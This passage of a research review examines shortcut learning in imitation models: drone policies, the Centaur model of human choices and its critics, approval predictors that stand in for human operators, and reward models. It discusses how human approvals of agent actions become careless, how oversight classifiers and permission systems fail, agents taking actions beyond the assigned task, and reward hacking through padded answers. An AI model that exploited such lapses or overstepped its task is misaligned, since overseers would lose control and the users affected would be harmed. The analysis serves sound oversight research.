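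How often such a policy succeeds under supervision is a poor guide to how well it performs alone. With the planner standing by, the success rate rose from 73.6 to 82.6 and then 94.0 per cent over three rounds. Without the planner, the same policies succeeded in 0, 21.1 and 12.8 per cent of missions.

Further rounds did not help, perhaps because the policy lacked information that more labels could not supply. The planner knew where every tree was, while the policy's camera covered only 73 degrees. In 34 per cent of the states that the first DAgger policy reached in the second round, the direction the planner recommended was outside the camera's view or lacked valid depth data.

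A safety filter with no learned parts helped more than any of these changes to training. It stores depth readings for 15 seconds and limits movement towards obstacles, including those that have left the camera's view. It raised success by 30 to 34 percentage points for all six policies, whatever they copied. For the first DAgger policy, crashes fell from 72.2 to 22.2 per cent of missions, although the share that ran out of time rose from 2.8 to 23.3 per cent. The filter prevents many of the collisions caused by the policy's reliance on the wrong cue, but it does not correct that reliance.

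### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | Must someone know the misleading cue? | What the expert provides besides demonstrations | Where the studies above tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding an input or using dropout | Yes | Nothing | Simulation, and a real car that also used other methods |
| Adversarial training | Yes | Nothing | Simulation |
| More weight on changes | Only that the policy copies past actions | Nothing | Simulated drone |
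| Gaze recordings | No | Eye tracking during demonstrations | Simulation |
| Markers and speech | No, but someone must know the true causes | A few minutes of preparation and commentary | Simulation and a real robot arm |
| Mask search by reward | No | Nothing, but it needs a reward and rollouts | Simulation |
| DAgger and takeovers | No | Labels or supervision while the learner acts | Simulation |

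Of the remedies in earlier sections, past-token prediction and BPP also improved performance on real robots, and both concern how a policy uses its history. But the best evidence on copying comes from simulation. The real-car experiment comes closest to testing a remedy for copying outside a simulator, but it doesn't show how much the dropout contributed.

When the misleading cue is an object in the scene, such as the bowl, the easiest remedy is often to move it between demonstrations. For copying, DAgger is the best-supported remedy when an expert is available and the learner can observe what the expert reacts to. If no expert is available, adversarial training is a reasonable choice for policies that receive measurements instead of images. Whichever remedy someone chooses, they should then repeat the swap test on every input that could reveal the same information, because the drone began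 relying on a different input as soon as the first source of its shortcut disappeared.

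## Models that predict people's choices in experiments

If people mostly repeat their choices, a model that predicts them can score well indefinitely by copying each person's previous choice. This works because the model never has to act, whereas a driving policy that only repeats its previous action will eventually crash. Psychology experiments are a good place to look for this fault, because researchers know what information each participant had and can withhold parts of it from the model.

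### Centaur

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, from *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). Centaur is the open language model Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The tasks include gambling on slot machines with unknown payouts, remembering digits and sorting objects into categories. The dataset presents each person's session as plain text, with the instructions followed by what the person saw, chose and earned on every trial. The training loss counted only the words that recorded a choice.

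Centaur's training amounts to behavioural cloning of 60,000 people. The policy is history-conditioned, since the prompt for each choice contains the person's earlier choices. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. On people held out of training, Centaur's loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialised psychological models, each designed for one kind of task. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 64, 56 and 57 per cent. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments for which Binz and colleagues had such a model.

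It also did well on some experiments outside its training data. The table gives losses, so lower is better.

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar planning task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Binz and colleagues then ran Centaur through experiments with its own earlier choices in the prompt. (They call this "open-loop" simulation, but it is a rollout in the sense used here.) In one experiment, the *horizon task*, people choose between two slot machines and have either one free choice or six. Centaur's average reward was 54.12, close to the human average of 52.78, and it explored uncertain options about as much as people did. In the planning task, Centaur's strategies varied across runs much as strategies vary across people.

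### Accuracy without the task

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) argues that much of Centaur's advantage comes from regularities in the order of people's choices. Xie and Zhu tested the effects of task information and choice history separately. Centaur still outperformed specialised models when the prompt contained no task, and it underperformed in other tasks when they removed the choice history. They worry that such a model neglects the influence of the task, which is usually what the experiment was designed to study.

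Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on four tasks with the prompts changed in three ways. They deleted the instructions, kept only the list of choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. Centaur beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or replaced, and on two of the four when it received only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions. However, its predictions were significantly worse after every change, so it did make some use of the original text.

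The specialised models were also unusually easy to beat on these tasks. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) lists the published losses alongside the loss from giving every option the same probability.

| Task | Centaur | Specialised model | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling where neighbouring options pay alike | 1.83 | 2.76 | 3.40 |
| Judging a quantity from several cues | 1.12 | 1.92 | 2.20 |
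| Learning which trees grow in which garden | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Learning several reward tasks at once | 0.57 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

Liu and Ding chose the tasks on which Centaur did best, which are also those with the largest gaps between Centaur and the specialised models. This favours tasks where the specialised model is weak as well as tasks where Centaur is strong. On the garden task, the specialised model did worse than chance.

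Another problem with using the instruction to press J as a test is that the rest of the prompt still shows a person pressing other keys. Someone who has ignored an instruction 20 times will probably ignore it again, so a model that always chose J would predict that person's choices less accurately than one that disregarded the instruction.

### When past choices are good evidence

People do repeat themselves, so a model can be right to rely on their past choices. Suppose that half the participants in an experiment press the left key 90 per cent of the time, and the other half press the right key 90 per cent of the time. A model with the same settings for everybody does best by giving each key a probability of 50 per cent, for a loss of 0.69. A model that has seen a long record of one person's choices can correctly give that person's favourite key 90 per cent, which lowers the average loss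 to 0.33. It needs no instructions to do this.

The way the models were tested also gives Centaur an advantage. Researchers usually fit a specialised model to each participant and test it on the same person's remaining trials, but Binz and colleagues tested every model on new people. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) argues that this puts traditional models at a disadvantage. Centaur can learn a new person's habits from the prompt, while a specialised model with fixed settings cannot.

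The reason a person repeats a choice determines whether a model can still predict it from past choices after conditions change. An impatient person keeps taking the smaller, immediate reward, and these choices are evidence of impatience that stays useful when the rewards change, provided the model also accounts for the new rewards. If the person has a habit, pressing the left key makes the next left press more likely, so the past choice is a cause of the next one. But a person may also keep choosing the left slot machine only because it keeps paying. The past choice and the next one then have a common cause, as in the brake light example, and a model that has learned only to repeat past choices will be wrong when the payouts change.

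An intervention can help to separate these cases. In the horizon task, the computer dictates the first four choices before participants choose freely. The dictated choices don't reflect a person's preferences, so a model that treated them as signs of preference would be wrong. If people then favoured the option they had been made to press more often, even when both options had shown them the same payouts and left them equally uncertain, that would be evidence of habit.

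### Letting the model choose for itself

Namazova and colleagues illustrate the difference between prediction and behaviour with a *reversal task*. One slot machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the rates swap after 50 trials. Suppose a person plays the first machine for 55 trials and the second for the remaining 45. A model that always repeats the person's previous choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the model plays by itself, starting on the first machine, it never switches, so it can expect 50 payouts, while the person can expect 77.

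Centaur showed a milder version of this fault. It predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but adapted only weakly to the swap when it made its own choices. In some runs it kept choosing the same machine, and in others it seemed to switch roughly at random. Llama's own choices looked more like the learner's. The recorded choices came from a simple learning algorithm, so this test does not directly compare Centaur with people, though people normally switch within several trials.

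The other two tests used human data. In the horizon task, Centaur predicted choices about as well as the specialised model. But when it played by itself, the number of choices remaining did not affect its play as it does people's, and its choices did not improve over the trials as people's did. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Psych-101, participants have to work out an unstated sorting rule and notice when it changes. The specialised model did better than Centaur at both prediction and behaviour. Centaur more often persisted with an old rule, and more often abandoned a correct one.

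The horizon result is hard to reconcile with that of Binz and colleagues. This may be partly because they tested average reward and allowed a difference of 3 points, which is about as large as the standard deviation among people. A model could pass that test without exploring as people do. But Binz and colleagues also found human-like exploration, which Namazova and colleagues did not. The two groups measured exploration differently, and neither result settles the matter.

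A possible reason for the stuck runs is the self-delusion described by Ortega and colleagues, in which a model treats its own actions as evidence. Treating actions as evidence is sometimes correct when simulating a person. In the two-key example, a simulated participant who starts with the left key should go on to press it more often, because the simulation has probably drawn a person who prefers the left. Across many runs, half the simulated people will prefer each key, as in the real group. But choosing a slot machine does not make it pay out, so a model that treats its own run of choices as evidence that the machine is good is making an error.

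### Removing one part of the prompt at a time

Oh and Gobet offer the most detailed reply to the shortcut criticism. They trained 14 language models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. With enough adjustable parameters in the added training layers, a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted new participants as well as Centaur did when they reran it. They then tested what eight of these smaller models use to make their predictions, but did not run these tests on Centaur itself.

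They divide the information available for predicting a choice into four parts:

P(Cₜ₊₁ | I, S₁…Sₜ₊₁, F₁…Fₜ, C₁…Cₜ).

I is the instructions, S the stimuli shown on each trial, F the feedback after each choice, and C the choices. The strongest form of the shortcut hypothesis is that past choices contain all the usable information about the next one. A weaker form is that the model may also use the layout of the text, such as where a reward is mentioned, but not the size of the reward.

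To compare experiments with different numbers of options, Oh and Gobet measure *information retention*,

R = (ln k − L_ablated) / (ln k − L_original),

where k is the number of options, L_original is the model's loss with the full prompt and L_ablated its loss after they remove something. The loss from giving every option equal probability is ln k. R is therefore 1 if removing the information makes no difference, and 0 if the model does no better than that even guess. The last column below illustrates R for a two-option task in which the full prompt gives a loss of 0.44.

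| What the prompt contains | Average R | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 | 64% |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 | 62% |
| Choices and layout, with the content of stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 | 49% |
| Choices only | −0.26 | 47% |

The last two prompts also keep a minimal description of the possible responses. Masking replaces details with general phrases, so a specific number of points becomes "some points". The averages cover 27 experiments, and the order was the same for all eight models. Masking the content accounts for 75.7 per cent of the total loss, compared with 12.5 per cent for the instructions and 11.7 per cent for the layout.

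This is strong evidence that these models do not merely copy past choices. A model that did so would have kept its accuracy when the content of the stimuli and feedback was removed. The result also confirms Liu and Ding's finding that removing instructions does little harm, and suggests that this need not reflect a shortcut, since a reader can often work out the task from 20 rounds of choices and payouts. Oh and Gobet also found that choice history alone was enough for accurate prediction in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had studied, but not on average across the larger set.

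### What a score below chance means

An R of −0.26 means that the reduced prompts led the models to give too much probability to the wrong options. A negative R cannot measure how useful past choices are for prediction, because a model trained only on choice histories could score zero by giving every option the same probability. If the histories contained anything useful, the best such model would score above zero.

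One likely reason is that the prompts were unfamiliar, like the noise histories in the navigation tests. A model that has learned to predict choices from the size of past rewards may still favour one option, without a good basis, when the prompt gives the rewards only as "some points". Replacing the real rewards with plausible ones from another participant would keep the text familiar but remove the link between the rewards and the original participant's choices.

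The ablation therefore shows what these models use, but not how well a model trained only on choice histories would predict choices. Such a model might come close to full accuracy in tasks where people often repeat their choices, but gain nothing from the histories where each trial is independent. Xie and Zhu could therefore be right that choice history is a powerful cue in some tasks, even though Oh and Gobet's models also depend heavily on content.

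The averages also need caution because a few hard-to-predict experiments can pull them down a long way. If a model's original loss in a two-option task is 0.66, it is only 0.03 better than guessing. A rise to 0.75 then gives an R of about −2, but a loss of 0.75 would give an R of only about −0.2 if the original loss were 0.44. The percentages also depend on the order in which Oh and Gobet removed the information. Instructions may matter little when the stimuli reveal the task but could matter more when the stimuli are hidden.

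### Shuffling the trials

Oh and Gobet also shuffled earlier trials to test whether the models relied on trial order when it should not matter. In one experiment, 768 people picked the odd one out from sets of three objects. The sets were independent, and participants received no feedback. The trained models' predictions hardly changed across 50 random orders of the earlier trials. A model that copied the most recent choice would have changed its prediction whenever a different choice came last, so the stable predictions are good evidence against copying in that task.

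The other experiment asked 1,295 people to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Each offer depended on the previous answer, so the offers gradually approached the point where the person found the two rewards equally attractive. Shuffling the order did affect the models' predictions in this experiment. Oh and Gobet regard this effect as correct because the shuffled sequences could not have occurred in the real experiment.

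That conclusion is less secure. Suppose each person has a stable level of patience, θ, and that each choice c depends only on θ and the current offer s. What past trials reveal about θ is then

P(θ | all offers and choices) ∝ P(θ) · P(c₁ | s₁, θ) · P(c₂ | s₂, θ) · …

The product is the same in any order. The rule that generated the offers does not change this, because it depended on the person's patience only through their answers. Shuffling would therefore not affect an ideal predictor of such people. The order of the offers may influence real people, in which case it should also affect a good model's predictions. But shuffling would also change a copycat's predictions, so a change does not show whether the model uses order for the right reason. The odd-one-out test is more informative, though it covers only one experiment.

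### Experiments the models had not seen

None of these ablations tests whether a learned regularity holds in a new kind of experiment, so Oh and Gobet tried their models on 18 unseen experiments from Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101. The raw losses on the two datasets are not comparable because the tasks differ, but training on Psych-101 clearly helped less on the new experiments. It lowered the average loss of the eight main models by about 0.10 on these, compared with 0.19 on the familiar ones. All 14 trained models beat the best untrained model on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones.

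Training sometimes made predictions worse. In the Stroop task, where people typically have to name the colour of a word that spells a different colour, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's loss rose from 0.28 to 0.63. Larger models generally did better on the new experiments, although size had made little difference on the familiar ones. On the 15 new experiments with a fixed set of options, Centaur closed 46 per cent of the gap between chance and perfect prediction, compared with 37 per cent for an untrained 14-billion-parameter model.

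Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, report more serious failures. Across several behavioural studies, they found that language models often learned accidental patterns that no longer held under new experimental conditions, and sometimes predicted the reverse of the true relationship. In a hypothetical case, if larger rewards always came with much longer waits in the training experiments, a model might learn that people avoid large rewards. It would then wrongly predict that people prefer the smaller reward when both are available immediately.

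There is also evidence of useful transfer. Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, tested Centaur on nine earlier studies of how people understand computer code. Participants did tasks such as working out a program's output or rating the code's readability. Centaur's predictions were closer than Llama's to the distribution of human answers. Centaur also relied significantly less than Llama on earlier trials and answers, and benefited more from information about the task. One would expect the opposite if training on Psych-101 had mainly taught Centaur to copy people's previous answers. But relying less than Llama on earlier answers does not show that Centaur relied on them only a little.

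### Prediction and explanation

Even a model that passed all these tests might not make choices the way people do. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of the mind has to propose mechanisms and so rule out some behaviour. They note that no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes. A language model trained on data showing that pattern could probably predict it well. Centaur's accuracy on real people is therefore weak evidence for any particular account of how their memory works.

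Binz and colleagues found that Centaur fails to predict some non-human behaviour. In a task about predicting another player's choices, it was right 64 per cent of the time when the player was human and 35 per cent when the player was artificial, a difference that people show too. This counts in favour of Centaur as a model of people, but it does not answer Orr and colleagues' objection that the same training method could fit almost any regular behaviour.

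Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term *ascription fallacy* for the mistake of inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like performance. They gave other language models information about the planning task without training them on it, and some matched human choices about as well as Centaur did. If different systems can produce similar results, a good match does not show which process produced the human choices.

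Oh and Gobet accept that their models do not explain how people choose, but propose using them to estimate a *noise ceiling*, the best prediction anyone could make given the randomness in people's behaviour. If a psychological theory has a loss of 0.56 and a trained model has a loss of 0.44, the theory is missing some predictable pattern. But that pattern may have little to do with the theory's subject. In the two-key example, it would be a preference for one key, which a theory of learning or memory need not explain. The ablations therefore help to interpret the gap as well as to judge the model.

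Researchers can also use a predictive model to develop theories that they then test on people. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories using Centaur's simulated choices, with 25 simulated participants in each experiment. The study then compared the theories with data from ten human experiments that were not used to develop them, and reports that theories built this way can generalise to people. The comparison with human data matters because a theory that fits only Centaur might describe one of Centaur's shortcuts.

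To find out whether a model relies on the same cue as people, researchers have to change that cue for both. In the reversal task, they could swap the machines' payouts at the same trial for people and for the model. If people then switch machines and the model does not, the model has missed something that guides their choices. If both switch, the model has passed a harder test than predicting the next choice in a record, but several rules could still produce the switch. One person might leave a machine after three losses in a row, while another keeps a running estimate of what each machine pays. Telling these two rules apart would take another experiment, such as one with three losses in a row on a machine that had long paid out reliably.

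## Models that stand in for a human operator's approval

An *approval predictor* predicts whether an operator would allow or block an action. It can take the operator's place, and its mistakes then affect which actions are carried out, whereas Centaur's mispredictions of choices in an experiment have no further effect. There is very little direct evidence on whether approval predictors learn shortcuts. The closest experiments measure how often a model agrees with people, or how well it works once it takes over, but they do not change one suspected cue for both the operator and the model.

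### A network that learned to block

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a network to take over from a human overseer. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched an agent learn an Atari game, which was slowed down to give the person time to react. The person blocked the agent's action whenever it was about to do something the researchers had defined as catastrophic. The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

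The researchers then trained a second network, the Blocker, to predict whether the person would block a proposed action, given the action and the screen image. They set its threshold low enough to avoid missing catastrophes, which meant accepting some false alarms. The Blocker then oversaw the agent alone for 12 to 24 hours.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with the Blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the Blocker later misclassified unfamiliar states, so the researchers retrained it on corrected labels. The final version cut deaths from about one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

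The Pong results are some evidence that the Blocker did not learn a shortcut. It learned from the mistakes of one agent, but it also stopped every catastrophe by agents of other designs, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone. A Blocker that had learned only the first agent's habits would probably have missed some. But the danger in Pong is just a position on the screen, and the overseers were two of the researchers who had defined it. Their decisions matched the danger almost exactly, which is not true of most operators.

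Examples of what to block can also be expensive to collect. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, so collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

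### Predicting what people will let an agent share

Wu, Yang and colleagues (*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, 2025) tried to predict which personal data people would let an AI agent share. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. For each of 20 tasks, participants decided whether the assistant could pass particular data to a tool, such as a passport number to a booking service. They could answer "always" or "never", or say yes or no for that occasion only.

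The predictor had to reproduce only the "always" and "never" answers, which made up slightly under half of all answers. This left out the cases where people wanted to be asked again, which are probably the hardest to predict. After further exclusions, 7,563 decisions by 181 people remained.

The predictor is a language model that receives the request, the participant's past decisions, and their age, education, gender and attitudes to AI and privacy. A second model finds participants with similar records and adds its most confident predictions to the prompt. The combined system was right 85.1 per cent of the time, and 94.4 per cent on the quarter of requests where it was most confident.

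Participants allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests, so a rule that always predicts "allow" would be right 69.3 per cent of the time. The table compares that rule with the predictor, in per cent.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Approvals predicted correctly | Refusals mistaken for approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "allow" | 69.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Model without past decisions | 66.9 | 65.7 | 30.6 |
| Model with decisions from 1 to 4 tasks | 77.7 | 79.1 | 25.4 |
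| Model with decisions from 4 to 16 tasks | 85.1 | 85.2 | 15.2 |

The model was more accurate than the simple rule only when it had past decisions. Without them, it still recognised about 69 per cent of refusals, while the rule recognises none, so the request and the personal details do carry information.

A person's past refusals can be good evidence of what they will refuse next, so relying on history is not necessarily a fault. Measuring how much the request matters would also require a test using the history alone. A rule that repeated each participant's usual answer might come close to 85 per cent, since many participants answered consistently. Wu and colleagues' main results do not include such a rule.

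Results for two of their participants suggest that whether the model relies on a shortcut varies from person to person. One participant allowed about the same share of requests in every area of life, and the model predicted this person's decisions with 98 per cent accuracy. The reported scores imply that this person refused roughly a tenth of requests and that the model predicted most of those refusals, so it did more than predict approval every time. The other participant mostly shared data about travel, health and the home but refused requests about finance, shopping and social life, and the model's accuracy was only 49 per cent. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model generalised approvals from the first group of areas to the second, and refusals from the second to the first. If so, it was using the person's general willingness to share as a shortcut and neglecting what the request was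 about.

The advice from similar participants may be another shortcut. Other people's decisions do not cause this participant's decision, but they usually match it because people broadly agree about which data are sensitive. The model still tended to follow the advice when it was wrong.

### Predicting when people take over

People can also object to an action by taking over, as a safety driver does in a self-driving car. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working on 400 tasks with an agent that operates websites. They then trained models to predict whether the user would step in, based on the web page, the earlier steps and the agent's proposed action.

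The best model was right on 85.3 per cent of 251 test steps. A rule that always predicts no intervention has the same accuracy. The other reported scores imply that the model caught 8 of the 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms, so it made as many errors as the rule, though not all the same ones.

Some interventions may have been impossible to predict. Users stepped in to correct mistakes and deal with awkward web pages, but also because of preferences they had not stated. For example, someone might ask for toothpaste and mention a brand only when the agent picks the wrong one. The preference causes the user to intervene, but the model cannot observe it, just as the drone's recordings did not include the tail light.

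Huq and colleagues also built an agent that asks for help only when a model predicts that the user will step in. Users rated it 36.8 per cent higher than the earlier agent, which suggests that even a weak predictor can be convenient. But only 4 of the 16 people who rated it had used the earlier agent, and the ratings don't show which cues the model used.

### What an approval records

So far, success has mostly meant agreement with people, but safety also depends on whether people's approvals are sound. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. A high rate is expected because most prompts concern harmless commands. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, and Anthropic suspects that many users approve individual commands by reflex.

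To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, regardless of session length. Unlike an approval predictor, it checks actions against criteria such as whether they are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

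Anthropic ran this comparison of its own product, although an outside vendor recruited the testers and recorded their answers. The announcement does not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command. The testers may also have been less careful than people working on their own code. Even so, the low refusal rate is a serious warning to anyone who plans to train a model on such approvals.

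For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 21 per cent said they approve by default, and 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline, and that systems should not treat them as stable preferences.

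Effort and confidence are unreliable signs of a good decision, so a model that learns only from decisions people made with care could still learn from bad ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants overseeing AI agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although how often they found the defects varied substantially.

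### A perfect copy of a tired reviewer

A hypothetical log shows what these figures imply for an approval predictor. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous, and users approve 97 per cent of all prompts but refuse dangerous ones as often as Anthropic's testers did. They then refuse 300 prompts, of which only about 14 are dangerous. The other 286 or so are for harmless actions that users refused for other reasons. The classifier in the last row is assumed to catch dangerous actions as often as Anthropic's did and, generously, never to block a harmless one.

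| Model | Agreement with users | Dangerous commands caught |
|---|---|---|
| Always approves | 97.0% | 0% |
| Copies the users perfectly | 100% | 13.6% |
| Judges the danger | 96.4% | 89% |

The model that catches the most dangers agrees least with the users. The model that copies the users perfectly misses 86.4 per cent of the dangers, and these misses can't be detected from the log alone, because it records those commands as approved.

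Session length can lead to either of the two faults, as can time of day for the operator who blocks more actions after lunch. People seem to approve more readily as a session goes on, although a prompt is no safer just because it comes later. The increase may arise because testers who reach 50 prompts differ from those who don't. But if tiredness explains it, a model that uses session length has correctly learned that the user gets tired.

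If the user instead reads every prompt, and most late prompts happen to be routine test runs, a model that approves every late prompt is causally confused. The test again changes only the cue, by showing the user and the model the same dangerous command early in some sessions and late in others.

| User's answer changes with session length | Model's answer changes with session length | Diagnosis |
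|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The model relies on a cue the user does not use |
| Yes | Yes, in the same way | The model correctly copies a user who relies on a poor cue |
| Yes | No | The model has missed a cause of the user's decisions, and may be safer for it |
| No | No | No sign of either fault from this cue |

Telling a model that every prompt is the first of the session could stop it from copying the user's tiredness, but even a perfect copy of a fresh tester would catch only about 17 per cent of the dangers. Most misses are therefore not due to tiredness, and removing that cue would not fix the labels. Reward models, which learn from people's preferences between outputs, can inherit poor judgement in the same way.

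### Approvals that loosen later checks

Some systems already use past approvals to decide how often to ask for approval. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent with a small classifier trained on a developer's approvals and denials. The classifier's 13 inputs include the size and riskiness of a change and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. If a developer has approved at least 90 per cent of past actions, the agent checks in less often, although some risky actions still require approval.

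Anthropic reports an average approval rate of 97 per cent, well above this limit. A developer who approves every prompt without reading it would qualify as easily as one who reads them all and finds nothing wrong. Once the agent stops asking, the developer has fewer chances to refuse, so errors in the record take longer to correct.

Shukla and colleagues tested the system on invented decisions from a cautious developer and a permissive one. It checked in on 6 of 11 operations for the cautious developer and 4 of 11 for the permissive one. This shows that the classifier adapts to the decisions on record, but the test doesn't show that a real developer's recorded decisions would reflect what the developer wants. Developers can also set fixed rules and withdraw trust from part of the code, which limits the harm from careless approvals.

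### Three ways of asking for permission

The same person may also answer differently depending on how a system asks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three designs in a study of 113 people who did not work in software. The participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond the assigned task.

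The first group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a language model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, setting each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Rules written by users |
|---|---|---|---|
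| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Prompts about excessive actions that users approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The reviewing model flagged all 7 excessive actions and 3 of the 11 actions that the task required. The users then approved 46 per cent of the prompts about excessive actions. A predictor trained on those answers would learn to allow much of what the reviewing model had correctly flagged.

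The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when prompted, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from approving every action was statistically reliable.

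Some excessive actions were welcome, as all 31 people in the rules group who were asked to approve phoning the airport to confirm a flight did so. Participants had nothing real at stake, and the designs differed in several ways at once. The higher approval rate under rules covers only actions that participants had chosen to decide case by case, so it does not show that writing rules makes people more lenient.

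Participants also contradicted themselves. Before the simulated day, Yan asked them how they would want the agent to handle some of the same actions. In the rules group, the agent later asked about an excessive action in 56 cases where the participant had answered "never", and the participant approved it in 24. A predictor trained on responses to the agent's prompts would learn to approve those actions, while one trained on the earlier answers would learn to refuse them. Neither answer is obviously the person's real preference, so whoever builds the predictor has to decide which one it should learn, and more data of either kind will not settle that.

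### Labels from what happened next

One way to avoid copying poor approvals is to train on labels that don't come from approvals. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes a model that decides when to interrupt a coding agent. Its training labels draw on what happened after the decision, such as whether the agent recovered by itself and whether it finished the task. This resembles de Haan and colleagues' choice between scoring a policy by its results and by its agreement with the expert. A cue such as session length should lose its influence if it is unrelated to the outcome. But these labels reward completing the task, which an agent can do while leaking a password.

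*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) proposes a system that would learn from both the record of approvals and rejections and the attacks it failed to stop. The study used 125 coding actions, language models as reviewers, and simulated tiredness, and has not tested the proposal on people.

### Tests for an approval predictor

An approval predictor should first beat two simple rules, one that always approves and one that repeats each person's usual answer. Evaluations should report its score on refusals separately, because refusals are rare. If people approve 97 per cent of the time, 1,000 logged decisions contain only about 30 refusals. Collecting as many refusals as Saunders and colleagues had catastrophes in Pong would take about 4,000 prompts.

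The next test keeps a person's history and swaps the request for another plausible one. If the person would answer the new request differently but the model's prediction hardly changes, the model relies too much on the history. Keeping the request and swapping in another person's history tests whether the model relies too much on the request. Both swaps keep the input realistic, whereas deleting the request would not.

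Suspected cues such as session length, time of day or the wording of the prompt should be checked with the paired test described above, making the same change for the operator and the model. A model that passes may still be copying bad decisions, so it should also be tested on planted commands known to be dangerous or harmless. Its score should reflect how many dangerous commands it blocks and how many harmless ones it lets through, regardless of what the operator would have decided.

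Finally, the predictor has to be tested in use. The history should not record its approvals as the operator's. Otherwise the predictor could treat each one as new evidence that the operator is permissive, which is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. The operator should also keep answering a random sample of prompts, including some that the predictor would have approved, because the log can't show that an approval was mistaken if no person saw it.

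## Models of human judgement used to train and grade AI systems

Developers also use models in place of the people who would judge an AI system or talk to it, and these models can go wrong in the same two ways as approval predictors. A *reward model* is trained on people's preferences, and developers use its scores to train or grade another system. A *language-model judge* is a general-purpose language model prompted to compare or score answers. A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the customer while developers test an agent.

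### How preferences become scores

To train a reward model, annotators read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here r is the score the model gives an answer. Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance that people prefer a, and a 1-point lead for a means a 73 per cent chance. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

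The formula does not represent why people chose an answer. Suppose annotators always pick the more thorough answer, which is the longer one in 80 per cent of pairs. A reward model that cannot detect thoroughness fits their choices best by scoring the longer answer ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, higher. Any system trained on that score can then gain about 1.4 points by padding its answers. A reward model that detected thoroughness perfectly would need no bonus for length, but one that detected it unreliably would still give some, for the same reason that the learner with the unreliable camera copied its previous action.

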